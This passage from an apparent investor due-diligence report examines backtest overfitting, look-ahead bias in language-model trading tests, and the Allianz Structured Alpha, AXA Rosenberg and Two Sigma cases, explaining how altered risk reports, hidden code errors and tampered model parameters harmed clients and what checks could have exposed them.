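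The Sharpe ratio did so badly partly because six months is a short time. Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck over six months would add a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only about 11% of the variation in results. So a low share of explained variation does not by itself prove that the backtests were misleading.

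The more backtests a Quantopian user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. This suggests that repeated testing inflated the backtest results. Short samples add noise to the later results, but that noise alone would not make the shortfall grow with the number of backtests. Many Quantopian users were amateurs. Professional researchers may be more careful, but they also have more computing power to search for a variant that did well by luck.

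### Backtests of models that already know the outcome

Language models can spoil a backtest even if the researcher runs it only once. When a model is trained on text from 2024, that text probably includes accounts of the March 2020 crash. If a researcher gives the model news from February 2020 and asks which shares to buy, its answer may draw on what happened next. This is called look-ahead bias.

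One way to measure the bias is to train models only on text from before a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models, each with a particular cutoff and trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It compares the returns from trading on the predictions of these and other models, some trained on text from the test period and some not.

| Model | Sharpe ratio without later text | Sharpe ratio with later text |
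|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Later text raised the Sharpe ratio by 70% for the weakest of these models, but by only 14% and 4% for the other two. A fourth model, ChronoGPT, did not benefit, but it was a poor predictor. Look-ahead bias therefore does not explain most of the high ratios in this test. But a ratio of 3.20 without later text still comes from a backtest, so an investor would need to know how many other versions the researchers had tried.

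Training a new model for every cutoff is expensive. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading systems, describes a cheaper approach, which is to remove company names and dates from the data and see whether the model can still trade profitably. A model might still recognise a famous crash from the prices alone. The most reliable test is to run the model on events that happen after its training ends, but this again leaves only a short record to judge.

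### Finding the fault

A longer record of the same kind helps little. Suppose an investor initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or a faker. If the manager then beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, the investor should still put the chance of a faker at about 43%, even assuming that a skilled manager never misses the target. A longer backtest is no better if the researcher used the extra years to choose the strategy.

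Unusually smooth returns are a useful warning of some problems. *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting* (Jylhä, 2011) found that misreported returns make funds look less risky than they are, and that misreporting is most common in young funds and in funds whose clients respond strongly to performance. Madoff's returns were suspicious because they were so smooth. But Capital Decimation Partners was more volatile than the S&P 500, so a search for smooth returns would have missed it. Fakers can also add random variation to their results, as they do in Makarov and Plantin's model.

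It can help to compare a fund's returns in rising and falling markets. Lo did this with an index of hedge funds that bought shares in emerging markets. The index tended to rise by only 1.6% when the S&P 500 rose by 10%, which made it look almost independent of the market, but it tended to fall by 14.9% when the S&P 500 fell by 10%. This check needs only past returns, but the record has to include some sizeable market falls.

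A list of holdings would have exposed Capital Decimation Partners immediately, because it would have shown thousands of sold puts. Lo invented a second fund to show that a list of holdings does not always expose such a strategy. Capital Decimation Partners II trades 500 ordinary stocks and holds no options. It owns 7,057 shares of one stock when the price is $40, increases this to 33,013 when the price falls to $36.50, and cuts it to 2,441 when the price reaches $41.25. It seems to be buying at low prices and selling at a profit.

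These trades copy the returns from selling a put option with a strike price of $25. The fund borrows to buy more shares as the price falls, so a long decline would leave it with a large, debt-funded position in a collapsing share. An investor could not see this risk from the fund's holdings on any one day. They would need to see how the holdings change with the price, or know the rule behind the trades.

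A stress test estimates what a fund would lose in a market fall that has not happened, so it does not depend on the fund's luck so far. For Capital Decimation Partners' first trade, the test would only need to calculate what the fund would owe if the index fell by 20%. For the second fund, it would also need to include the shares the fund would buy as prices fell. Investors can rely on the result only if the manager cannot change it before they see it. The managers of Allianz's Structured Alpha, a real options strategy with hidden losses, were able to change theirs.

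## Allianz Structured Alpha: risk reports altered before investors saw them

Allocators usually see stress test results in a risk report. At Allianz Global Investors U.S., part of the German insurer Allianz, staff whose pay did not depend on the funds' performance ran these tests every day. Portfolio managers changed some of the figures before investors saw them.

### What a risk report contains

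Investors who hold many funds want risk reports in one format so that they can add up the figures. In 2011, a working group of investors, managers and service providers, including D.E. Shaw, published a standard template for these reports, called the Open Protocol. Under SBAI's *Open Protocol Revised Manual* (2021), managers fill it in from their actual positions at the end of the month.

| Part of the report | What the investor learns |
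|---|---|
| Exposures | The fund's bets on rising and falling prices, as percentages of its assets, by asset class, sector and region |
| Liquidity | How much of the portfolio the fund could sell within a day, a week, a month or longer |
| Counterparties | The fund's exposure to the firms it deals with |
| Value at risk | A loss the fund should exceed only rarely |
| Sensitivities | How much the fund gains or loses when a market moves slightly |
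| Stress tests | What the fund would lose in a specified market shock |

Suppose a fund has $100 million, owns shares worth $150 million and has sold short shares worth $110 million. It reports long exposure of 150% and short exposure of 110%. SBAI (2020) told the European markets regulator that investors can calculate leverage from such figures. Here, the fund's bets add up to 2.6 times its assets. If the sector page shows energy at 30% long and 10% short, investors also know that a slump in oil companies would hurt the fund, but they cannot copy its trades because they do not know which oil companies it owns.

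Managers can limit the detail further by choosing among three grades, of which only the first is compulsory. For regions, the first grade gives only broad areas of the world, the second separates advanced from developing economies, and the third names countries.

The liquidity figures assume that a fund trades no more than 15% of a security's average daily volume. A fund with three million shares of a stock that trades one million shares a day could therefore sell 150,000 a day and would need 20 trading days to sell them all.

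Exposure figures are a poor guide to the risk of a fund that sells options. The template counts an option by its delta, which is how much its price changes when the underlying market moves by a dollar. A fund that sells puts covering $100 million of shares, with strike prices far below the market and a delta of 0.05, reports an exposure of only $5 million. If the market falls to the strike price, the delta rises to about 0.5 and the same puts count as $50 million. An investor needs a stress test to anticipate that increase. SBAI's manual requires every manager to report stress tests, but SBAI's *FAQ for Open Protocol Reporting* only encourages managers to do so.

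### An options fund with crash protection

About 114 institutional investors put roughly $11 billion into Allianz's Structured Alpha funds, according to the SEC (2022). The investors included pension funds for teachers, bus drivers and clergy. Each fund aimed to match a market index and earn an extra return by trading options. Much of that extra return came from selling options, which earns steady premiums until the market moves sharply.

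Allianz told investors that it used some of the premiums to buy protection. It said it always bought more puts than it sold, with strike prices 10% to 25% below the market. In one slide, it promised that the portfolio was "protected from an overnight crash".

Protection became more expensive in late 2015, and Gregoire Tournant, who ran the funds, complained that his colleagues were spending too much on it. The Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that he told Trevor Taylor, the other lead manager, to buy cheaper puts, and enough of them to pass a stress test used by Allianz's own risk department. The marketing material still promised puts with strike prices 10% to 25% below the market, but in one of the funds the average strike was often more than 30% below, and after February 2018 often more than 40% below.

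A simplified example shows how cheap puts can satisfy a test without giving much protection. Suppose an index stands at 100, a put with a strike of 80 costs $1, and a put with a strike of 50 costs 5 cents. If a test assumes the index falls to 40, the first put pays $40. Four puts with a strike of 50 would also pay $40 in total but cost only 20 cents. But if the index falls to 65, the first put pays $15 and the four cheaper ones expire worthless.

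The fee arrangement rewarded this saving. Allianz charged no management fee but took 30% of each fund's returns above its benchmark, which it shared with the managers. If cheaper puts saved 1% of assets a year, $11 billion of funds would earn an extra $110 million, and Allianz would receive up to $33 million of that. Tournant and Taylor each received $13 million in 2019.

### Changing the numbers

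From about 2015, another Allianz subsidiary, Investment Data Services (IDS), produced the funds' daily risk reports. Allianz advertised IDS's independence, but investors who asked for the reports got them from the portfolio managers' group, not from IDS.

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* records that Tournant and a third manager, Stephen Bond-Nelson, altered more than 75 risk reports. These went to six investors and to four consultants who advised about 35 other investors. In one report, a manager changed the estimated loss in a market crash from 42.1505489755747% to 4.1505489755747% by deleting the 2. In another, Bond-Nelson halved a loss figure of 30.82%, and in a third he subtracted 20 percentage points from one of 30.95%.

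Tournant also changed records of past losses. In June 2016, an investor asked for one fund's daily returns. A colleague forwarded the figures to Tournant and pointed out that 24 August 2015 was "a large outlier", because the fund had lost 18.26% that day. Tournant changed the loss to 9.26% and reduced some of the gains on nearby days. The smaller gains presumably kept the daily figures consistent with the longer-term returns the investor already had. A fund needs a gain of 22.3% to recover from a loss of 18.26%, but only 10.2% to recover from a loss of 9.26%.

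Even the false figure gave investors reason to question the fund. It showed a loss more than twice as large as the S&P 500's fall of about 4% that day, although the fund was sold as protected against crashes.

Investors who asked for actual positions also received altered data. Tournant sent one prospective client a list of 576 positions, 31 of which he had edited to show options the fund had sold as options it owned. He also changed their labels, for example from "short puts" to "tail risk hedge". The client invested. Taylor altered another spreadsheet so that a put with a strike price 45.01% below the market appeared to be 24.71% below it, just inside the promised range.

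The managers also altered spreadsheets that estimated what individual trades might lose. According to the indictment, Tournant did not want investors to see possible losses of more than five times the premium collected. Making the changes by hand was tedious, so Taylor wrote an 18-step guide and emailed it to him in a password-protected file.

### Controls that did not cover the reports

Tournant told one investor that Allianz was a "master cop" that monitored every position he took. Allianz described three lines of defence: the business itself, the risk, compliance and legal departments, and internal audit. Legal and compliance staff had approved marketing material that promised investors protection, but none of the three lines checked whether the funds held it.

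No one compared the reports IDS produced with the ones clients received. Compliance did not have to review reports to existing clients, and the control departments did not know that the managers were sending many of them. A comparison would have taken minutes, because the altered stress loss had the same 13 digits after the decimal point as the original.

Internal auditors came closest to finding the problem in 2017, when they noticed outdated risk figures in the marketing material and recommended a thorough review. But they gave the job to product specialists in Tournant's group, whose pay depended on the funds' performance, and nobody outside the group checked the claims about protection.

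Several colleagues saw the managers changing figures and accepted the explanation that they were correcting back-office errors. This was plausible because the back office did make errors. Besides making the data less accurate, those errors gave the managers an excuse to edit reports. A rule that only IDS could correct an IDS report would have removed that excuse.

The Department of Justice found no evidence that anyone outside the group knew of the fraud before March 2020. If nobody did, the firm's other departments failed because nobody had assigned them to check. An allocator could have discovered this by asking who compared the funds' positions with what investors had been promised. "Independent risk oversight" would have been an incomplete answer without the name of whoever did the check and a description of it.

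### What the pension funds knew

In February and March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets, the funds lost more than $7 billion in value. The SEC put investors' losses at more than $5 billion. The Department of Justice counted $3.2 billion in lost principal, a figure that excludes earlier profits. Allianz liquidated two of the funds at the end of March, and the rest later closed.

The Arkansas Teacher Retirement System had about $1.62 billion, almost 9% of its portfolio, in three of the funds at the start of the year. It sued Allianz in July over losses of $774 million. Institutional Investor's *Teachers Pension Lost 774M in Allianz Volatility Funds Lawsuit* (2020) reports that after the losses, the pension system's consultant, Aon, blamed "active management missteps" and a breakdown in risk management, and complained that Allianz would not explain what had happened. Allianz replied that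 it had managed the portfolio "in accordance with its design" throughout.

Other investors sued too. *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Allianz Global Investors U.S. LLC et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, summarises twelve of the cases. The court had to assume at that stage that the investors' allegations were true, so its summary gives only their side. The investors said Allianz had told them that "under no scenario" could a fall in share prices force the funds to meet a margin call, a broker's demand for more collateral. By mid-March, many of the funds had lost enough to face margin calls.

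Lehigh University had invested in Structured Alpha since 2011 and received monthly risk reports. In late 2018 Allianz told Lehigh about one change to the protective puts, and Lehigh still moved another $35 million into one of the funds in 2019. In February 2020 Lehigh's funds fell nearly 19% while the market fell 9%. Lehigh asked why, and Allianz answered that the damage was "well-contained", but Lehigh went on to lose about 75% of its investment.

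Allianz argued that Lehigh should have investigated the disclosed change. The fund documents also allowed Allianz to change strategy without notice, and investors had signed a statement that they relied only on those documents and their own research. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let Lehigh's fraud claims proceed, partly because she distinguished changing a strategy from abandoning it while still describing it to clients. The lesson for allocators is that the contract should specify any protection that matters to their decision to invest, and who will verify it.

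But a contract did not protect the funds' largest investor, which had put in more than $1.3 billion. Its written agreement required Allianz to aim for lower returns, and so take less risk, when markets were calm. The agreement also made Tournant responsible for following it day to day. He exceeded the agreed targets, sometimes by as much as 200%, and showed the investor false reports in which the targets had been met.

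The managers deceived some of the clients who asked the most questions, because each request for information was a chance to falsely reassure them. Tournant altered an analysis of where a German investor's returns had come from to exaggerate spending on protection, and the investor was "very impressed" by it.

Better information would have helped investors. BLB&G (2020), the law firm for Arkansas Teacher and Milwaukee's pension fund, analysed one fund's actual positions at the end of February 2020. The fund had sold puts worth $117 million and owned puts worth $67 million, so it stood to lose if the market kept falling. The crash had already begun by then, but genuine position lists from earlier years would have shown how far below the market the protective puts were. The unaltered IDS reports showed a loss of 42% in a stress test.

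### Guilty pleas and sentences

Allianz Global Investors U.S. pleaded guilty to securities fraud in May 2022. It was ordered to pay a criminal fine of about $2.3 billion, forfeit about $463 million and pay more than $3 billion to victims, according to CIO. It also agreed to a $675 million civil penalty and lost the right to advise American mutual funds for ten years. Arkansas Teacher settled its own case for $642 million, about 83% of the loss it claimed, according to General Counsel News' *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System Reaches $642M Settlement in Pension Loss Lawsuit*.

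Taylor and Bond-Nelson agreed to plead guilty in 2022, and Tournant pleaded guilty to two counts of investment adviser fraud in June 2024. All three received criminal sentences, and the SEC obtained final civil judgments against them on 26 November 2025 (SEC, 2025).

| Manager | Sentence | Fine | Forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregoire Tournant | Three years' probation and 18 months' home incarceration | $250,000 | $17.6 million |
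| Trevor Taylor | Three years' probation | $4,000 | $13.5 million |
| Stephen Bond-Nelson | Three years' probation and three months' home confinement | $4,000 | $1.6 million |

All three are barred from the industry. The civil judgments ordered them to repay only what they had already forfeited, so they owed nothing more. Tournant had earned more than $60 million from Allianz during the fraud, and his fine and forfeiture came to less than a third of that. Investors recovered much of their money because a large insurer backed the funds, which clients of a small hedge fund firm could not count on.

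### Getting the figures from someone else

The simplest remedy would have been for IDS to send its reports straight to investors. IDS belonged to Allianz, so it was not fully independent, but the managers could not have edited reports sent this way. At most funds, the administrator and the prime broker can send their own figures directly to investors. Investors should also look up those firms' contact details on their own, since a dishonest manager could supply a false address.

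Some investors pay a risk aggregator to calculate a fund's risk. MSCI, which sells this service, advertises that it has no affiliation with any administrator, bank or hedge fund. This independence protects the calculation, but the result will still be wrong if the manager supplies false data. If Tournant had sent an aggregator his list with 31 reversed positions, the aggregator would have correctly calculated the risk of a portfolio the fund didn't hold. The aggregator therefore needs to get its data from the administrator or broker.

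A separately managed account goes further, because the investor chooses the broker or custodian and gets every position directly from it. The investor can also set limits on the account and revoke the manager's authority to trade without waiting for a redemption date. Structured Alpha's largest client was the only investor in a group of funds, which resembles a separately managed account. But Allianz both managed those funds and traded for them, and the client relied on Tournant's reports, with no source of information of its own.

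These accounts require the investor to negotiate contracts with brokers and pay for administration, which is worthwhile only for a large investment. The investor also needs staff or a consultant who can interpret the positions. Someone who received a genuine list of 576 options would still have had to calculate how much those options would lose in a crash.

Managers often object that transparency reduces returns. Aggarwal and Jorion (2012) tested this in *Is There a Cost to Transparency?*, treating a manager's willingness to offer separately managed accounts as a sign of transparency, and found no evidence that the more transparent funds performed worse. But managers with the most valuable secrets may refuse such accounts, so the result does not show that disclosure would be harmless for every fund. It still suggests that allocators who insist on these accounts can find good managers. Showing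 positions to one client under a confidentiality agreement is also much less risky than publishing them.

### What accurate reports can miss

An unaltered report can still contain a poorly supported number. LJM, another manager of options funds, told investors that one of its funds could lose an estimated 20% on its worst day. The SEC (2021) alleged that LJM got this figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounding up. LJM's software ran stress tests every trading day, but LJM did not use them for the estimate. Direct delivery of the report would not have helped LJM's investors, because they needed to ask how LJM had calculated the figure.

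Even a carefully calculated report covers only one fund, and the danger may come from other funds with the same positions. In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative share funds suddenly lost money together, although the wider market rose on two of the worst days. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which each day bought shares that had recently done badly and sold short those that had done well.

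The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. Its daily volatility in the previous year had been about 0.5%. Many real funds borrowed to enlarge their bets. A fund with bets four times as large would have lost more than a quarter of its capital in those three days. On Friday the strategy gained 5.92%, so funds that had cut their positions on Thursday missed most of the recovery.

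Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund began selling quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further. The rapid rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably not have recovered so fast if bad news about the companies had caused the losses. The explanation is still an inference from prices, since they could not identify the first seller.

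An accurate risk report from any of these funds might have looked reassuring. The fund's bets on rising and falling shares would have roughly cancelled out, and it could have held hundreds of heavily traded shares. But the report would not have shown the effect of other funds selling the same shares at the same time. Suppose ten funds each hold three million shares of a company that trades a million shares a day. Under the Open Protocol's liquidity calculation, each can correctly report that it needs 20 trading days to sell its holding at 15% of normal volume. If all ten start selling at that rate together, they are trying to sell one and a half times the normal volume each day.

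Crowding can also cause losses more slowly. In June and July 2025, many quantitative equity funds lost money over several weeks as shares that they and others had sold short kept rising. An allocator with separately managed accounts at several firms can compare the positions to see how much they overlap, and run a stress test in which every shared position moves against it at once. But it cannot see the portfolios of funds it hasn't invested in, and one of those may be the first to sell.

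## AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma: faults inside the model that clients could not see

A risk report can describe a portfolio accurately even when the model that chose the portfolio is not working as its makers intended. This happened at two quantitative managers, AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma. The faults were in the models' code and settings, which clients could not see. Regulators did not accuse either firm of stealing assets or, as at Allianz, of altering risk reports.

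### A missing conversion

Barr Rosenberg, a pioneer of quantitative investing, co-founded a group that ran 1,421 portfolios for clients. A research centre within the group wrote one large model, which selected the investments largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an order the firm accepted without admitting or denying its findings, divides the model into three parts. An alpha model rated companies on their earnings and valuation. A risk model estimated the risks specific to each company and the common risks that affect many shares at once, such as a slump in one industry or country. An optimiser balanced the two sets of estimates to produce a recommended portfolio for each client.

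In April 2007 the research centre introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser. Some of the model's estimates were percentages and others were decimals, so a risk of 8% could appear as either 8 or 0.08. The programmers left out the step that should have converted the decimals to percentages. The optimiser therefore treated common risks as about a hundredth of their real size and gave them almost no weight.

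As a simplified example of the effect, suppose the optimiser scores each portfolio by its expected gain over the benchmark, minus a quarter of a point for every percentage point of common risk.

| Portfolio | Expected gain | Common risk | Correct score | Score with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in oil companies | 3% | 8% | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 0.02 = 2.98 |
| Spread across industries | 2% | 2% | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 0.005 = 1.995 |

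A working optimiser would choose the second portfolio, but one with the error would choose the first and put far more of the client's money in oil than the firm intended.

The research centre ran simulations before introducing the new risk model, but the simulations did not reveal the error. Simulations can easily miss this kind of fault because the faulty code still produces portfolios that look reasonable. The oil-heavy portfolio might even do well if oil shares rose during the simulated period.

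A test with a known answer would have been more useful. A tester could have doubled the estimated risk of the oil industry and run the optimiser again. A working optimiser would have cut the oil holdings, while the faulty one would have left them almost unchanged. The SEC also found that nobody had independently checked the programmers' work. An independent reviewer might have noticed the mismatched units, although reviewers can miss errors.

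### Who knew about the error

In June 2009 an employee comparing another new risk model with the 2007 version got unexpected results. He traced them to the missing conversion, told Rosenberg and a few colleagues, and argued for fixing it immediately.

Rosenberg refused and said the fix should wait for the new risk model, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), which he also settled without admitting or denying the findings. He told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet. When the employee asked whether to inform the group's chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

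Delaying a fix can be sensible, because any change to a live model may introduce a new error and a firm may prefer to test several changes together. But that didn't justify keeping the error from the chief investment officer, and Rosenberg never asked for a serious estimate of how much harm it was doing. Rosenberg, who chaired the group, also had a financial interest in the matter, because he owned or controlled 21% of the group and received large payments that came from clients' fees.

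The error was hard to keep secret because clients were already complaining about poor returns and about having too much money in particular industries. In response, a team in London had been testing the model since at least the start of 2009, and it discussed its findings with the employee who had discovered the error. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the research centre's staff admitted it to the team.

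| Who learned of the error | When |
|---|---|
| Rosenberg and a few research staff | Late June 2009 |
| The London team | Early September 2009 |
| The group's chief executive | Late November 2009 |
| The SEC | 31 March 2010 |
| Clients | 15 April 2010 |

On 24 September the firm's investment committee approved a change that would correct the error, but some members did not know the error existed. The firm fixed its American portfolios that month and the others by early November. In early October a director asked at a board meeting about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in it.

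The firm also gave clients false answers. In July it told one client that market volatility explained its poor returns. In August it told a mutual fund client that the model's controls on common risks were working. Some of the staff who gave these answers may have believed them, since Rosenberg had kept the error from most of the firm.

After the chief executive found out, the firm spent until mid-March 2010 investigating the error and taking legal advice about whether it had to disclose it. That month the SEC told the firm it would soon begin an examination. The firm reported the error at the end of the examiners' first day in its offices and told clients two weeks later. It might eventually have told them without an examination, but it had finished fixing the error by early November 2009, five months before they heard about it.

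### What the error cost

The firm hired Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, to estimate the losses. For each month, Cornerstone estimated how much the error had increased each portfolio's exposure to common risks and how that extra exposure had affected returns. Suppose the error left a $100 million portfolio with an extra 5% in bank shares, and those shares trailed the rest of the portfolio by 10% that month. The error would have cost the client 0.5%, or $500,000. Cornerstone then carried each month's effect forward, as if the client had reinvested the missing money.

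By this method, the error cost 608 portfolios about $217 million, an average of roughly $357,000 each. An accidental bet on an industry pays off if the industry does well, which may partly explain why the error did not harm the other 813 portfolios.

When the SEC (2011) announced the charges against Rosenberg, it linked the $217 million loss to the firm's delay in telling clients. In its order against the firm, it attributed the loss to the coding error itself, which fits the dates better. The faulty code had been in use for about 26 months when the employee found the error, and the firm took another three to five months to correct it. Rosenberg's decision prolonged the losses, but most of them had probably occurred before he made it.

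The firm agreed to repay the whole $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

### Procedures the research centre did not follow

AXA Rosenberg's written policy required staff to report any breakdown in risk management to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel if it caused an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000. The coding error cost clients more than $200 million.

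The policy failed because the staff who had to follow it worked for Rosenberg, who told them not to. He led an informal "micro group" of long-serving employees, and only he and the group had full access to the model's code. None of them had any compliance duties. Colleagues elsewhere could test the model's results, as the London team did, but they had to infer the fault from the portfolios.

The firm also told clients about controls it barely used. It said its investment committee reviewed and approved changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. It said its internal controls covered the research centre, but the internal audit programme did not.

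The SEC made the firm bring the research centre under its normal controls and have the centre's director report to the chief executive. The firm also had to let staff report problems anonymously and directly to a compliance committee. It had to hire an outside consultant with expertise in quantitative investing to review how it reported errors, recorded changes to the code and kept old versions. The firm could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's agreement, and the consultant could not take other work from the firm until two years after the job ended. Those terms made the consultant more independent than most reviewers a manager hires for itself.

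### Two Sigma's locked code and open settings

John Overdeck and David Siegel founded Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, in 2001. Its researchers build models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments, and the firm approves each model before using it to trade.

Two Sigma locked the code of its approved models, but it kept key parameters for some of them in a database that many employees could edit. Parameters are numbers the code uses in its calculations, such as how many days of past prices to consider or how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Changing them can greatly change a model's forecasts even when the code stays the same.

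Employees began warning about the database in 2019. Two Sigma fixed part of the problem in 2022, but one researcher, Jian Wu, was able to keep changing his models until August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly altered at least fourteen models, starting in November 2021. Wu had told Two Sigma that these models produced unique forecasts, but the SEC says his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of the firm's other models.

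Suppose, for example, that an established model predicts a share will rise by 1%, while a new model's own evidence suggests 0.2%. A parameter sets the weight the new model gives to the established model's forecast. At zero, the new model predicts a rise of 0.2%, and at 0.9 it predicts 0.92% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.2%). The locked code is identical in both cases, but at 0.9 the new model is mostly copying the established one.

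If the established model is good, the copy will look good too, and its author may get the credit. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts reduces the typical error to 10 ÷ √2, or about 7.1 points, but if one forecast copies the other, the error stays at 10. A firm that mistakes the copy for an independent forecast will be too confident and will tend to place a larger bet than it should. This fits the SEC's allegation that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

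Prosecutors also say that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once the firm released them. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, they say that after the firm discovered his changes, he made more to hide the earlier ones. If they are right, a record of changes would have been useful only if Wu could not edit it.

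Wu's pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to about $23 million in 2022. A firm that pays researchers for a model's performance gives them a reason to tamper with whatever the firm measures. The firm can reduce this risk by having someone else run the tests and holding back part of the pay until another team confirms that the live model still matches the one the firm approved.

### Why Two Sigma's results gave no warning

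The changes earned some Two Sigma funds more than $400 million and cost others about $165 million. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) gives the firm's own figures as $450 million and $170 million. Either way, the funds as a group gained more than $200 million, so anyone watching the firm's total results would have seen nothing wrong.

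Clients of the losing funds would also have struggled to notice. Suppose the changes cost a fund 1% a year, and its annual returns normally varied around their expected level by 10 percentage points. By the formula applied earlier to Renaissance's record, a client would need about 384 years of returns to distinguish that loss from bad luck.

The gains do not cancel the harm, because they went to different clients. The winners included funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invested. Clients of those funds had also taken on risks the firm had not approved, and the same changes could have lost them money in a different market.

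Two Sigma told investors about the losses in October 2023 and repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle the SEC's case. The SEC found that the firm had failed to respond reasonably to weaknesses it knew about and lacked reasonable written policies for its models. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the agency's acting head of enforcement, criticized the firm for "doing nothing for years."

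### Wu's defence and the case against him

Wu denies responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that he was trying to make the firm identify employees who had spoken to investors and journalists, so he could sue them for defamation.

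The SEC's settlement with Two Sigma supports his criticism of its controls, but weak controls would explain only how he was able to change the models. Prosecutors also accuse him of misleading the firm about what the models did and concealing his actions. Even if researchers commonly skipped approvals, as he claims, that would not excuse such deception. It would matter to clients, though, because other researchers' models could also have differed from the versions the firm approved.

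Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) reports that Wu admitted in August 2023 to changing models without approval. Two Sigma suspended him that month, according to West Side Spirit, and prosecutors say the firm dismissed him in 2024. He reportedly returned to China.

In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with money laundering and two kinds of fraud. Each of the three counts carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive and are seeking to seize his Manhattan apartment. The SEC sued him the same day, asking the court to make him repay his gains and bar him from the investment advice business. As of early December 2026 there had been no public report of an arrest, a plea or a judgment, so no court has tested the allegations.

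### What clients could have noticed

AXA Rosenberg's clients noticed a symptom of the fault. Their portfolios held too much in some industries, which the optimiser was supposed to prevent. They could have asked the firm what limits the model was supposed to apply to industry bets and why their portfolios seemed to exceed them. Market volatility, the explanation the firm gave one client, can account for poor returns much better than it can for a portfolio that repeatedly buys too much of one industry.

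The firm could still have given another false answer. But honest client-facing staff would have found a specific question harder to answer without asking the research centre. The clients' complaints did prompt the London team's tests.

Two Sigma's clients had no comparable sign of a fault. Their portfolios might have held somewhat more or less of a stock than the firm intended, but they had no way of knowing what it intended. In January 2023 an anonymous user of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu posted their pay, including $23.5 million for 2022, and people in the industry guessed that the user worked at Two Sigma. A client who saw the post would have learned only that some researcher there was extremely well paid.

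The closest thing to a public warning was a regulatory filing in March 2023, in which Two Sigma disclosed that disagreements between its founders, Overdeck and Siegel, were affecting employees' ability to carry out important research, engineering and business projects. The filing did not mention the database, but it gave allocators a reason to ask which engineering projects were late and whether any of them concerned the safety of the models. Wu later blamed the feud for the weak controls, though he had an obvious interest in doing so.

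### Questions about a model that nobody will show

Some allocators, such as Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation, already ask who validates changes to a model's parameters. Asking this at Two Sigma would have led an investor directly to the database.

| Question | Evidence to request | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the code or the settings? | A current list of people with editing rights | Rosenberg's small group had sole access to all the code | Many employees could edit key parameters |
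| Who checks each change? | The reviewer's name and a few recent reviews | Nobody independent checked the linking code | Wu could change parameters after the firm had approved a model |
| What does the firm log? | A dated list of changes and approvals | The SEC ordered a review of how it recorded errors and changes | Unapproved changes continued for almost two years |
| Who must hear about an error? | The policy and a recent incident report | Rosenberg overrode the policy | Staff warnings did not produce a full fix for four years |
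| Can staff report a problem outside the firm? | Reporting rules and the standard exit agreement | The SEC required an anonymous channel inside the firm | Exit agreements discouraged complaints to regulators |

AXA Rosenberg let too few people read its code, so few could find the error, while Two Sigma let too many people edit its settings. A manager can avoid both problems by letting many staff read and test a model but very few change it, and only with a second person's approval. Wider access makes it easier for an employee to steal the code, so a manager may reasonably restrict reading to an independent review team.

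An allocator should ask for records as well as descriptions, because AXA Rosenberg's description of its investment committee was misleading. The minutes of the last four meetings would have shown how seldom the committee met. An allocator can also compare the number of parameter changes with the number of approvals, without knowing what any of the parameters do. If a firm's database records 40 changes in a quarter and the firm can produce approvals for only 12, the other 28 need an explanation.

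The manager can also show that its live model is the one it approved. At approval, it would store a protected copy of the code and parameters. Later, it would run that copy on a recent day's data and compare the forecasts with those the live model produced. If the forecasts differ, either the model or its data has changed. The allocator could choose the day and see only the result of the comparison. At Two Sigma, this check could have exposed changes made after approval, if Wu could not edit the stored copy.

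Guarding against changes to the approved model would not have helped at AXA Rosenberg, because the approved version already contained the error. Finding that error required an independent review of the code or a test with a known answer, such as doubling the oil industry's risk. Two Sigma would have needed to repeat any such test after release, because Wu allegedly waited until then to make his changes. An allocator should therefore ask what checks a manager runs both before and after a model goes into use.

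#### Telling clients about errors

Whoever built a model should not decide alone whether an error in it is serious. Rosenberg made that decision alone, and nobody measured the harm properly until long after the error was found. A manager can require staff to log every error and have someone outside the model's team estimate its effect on clients.

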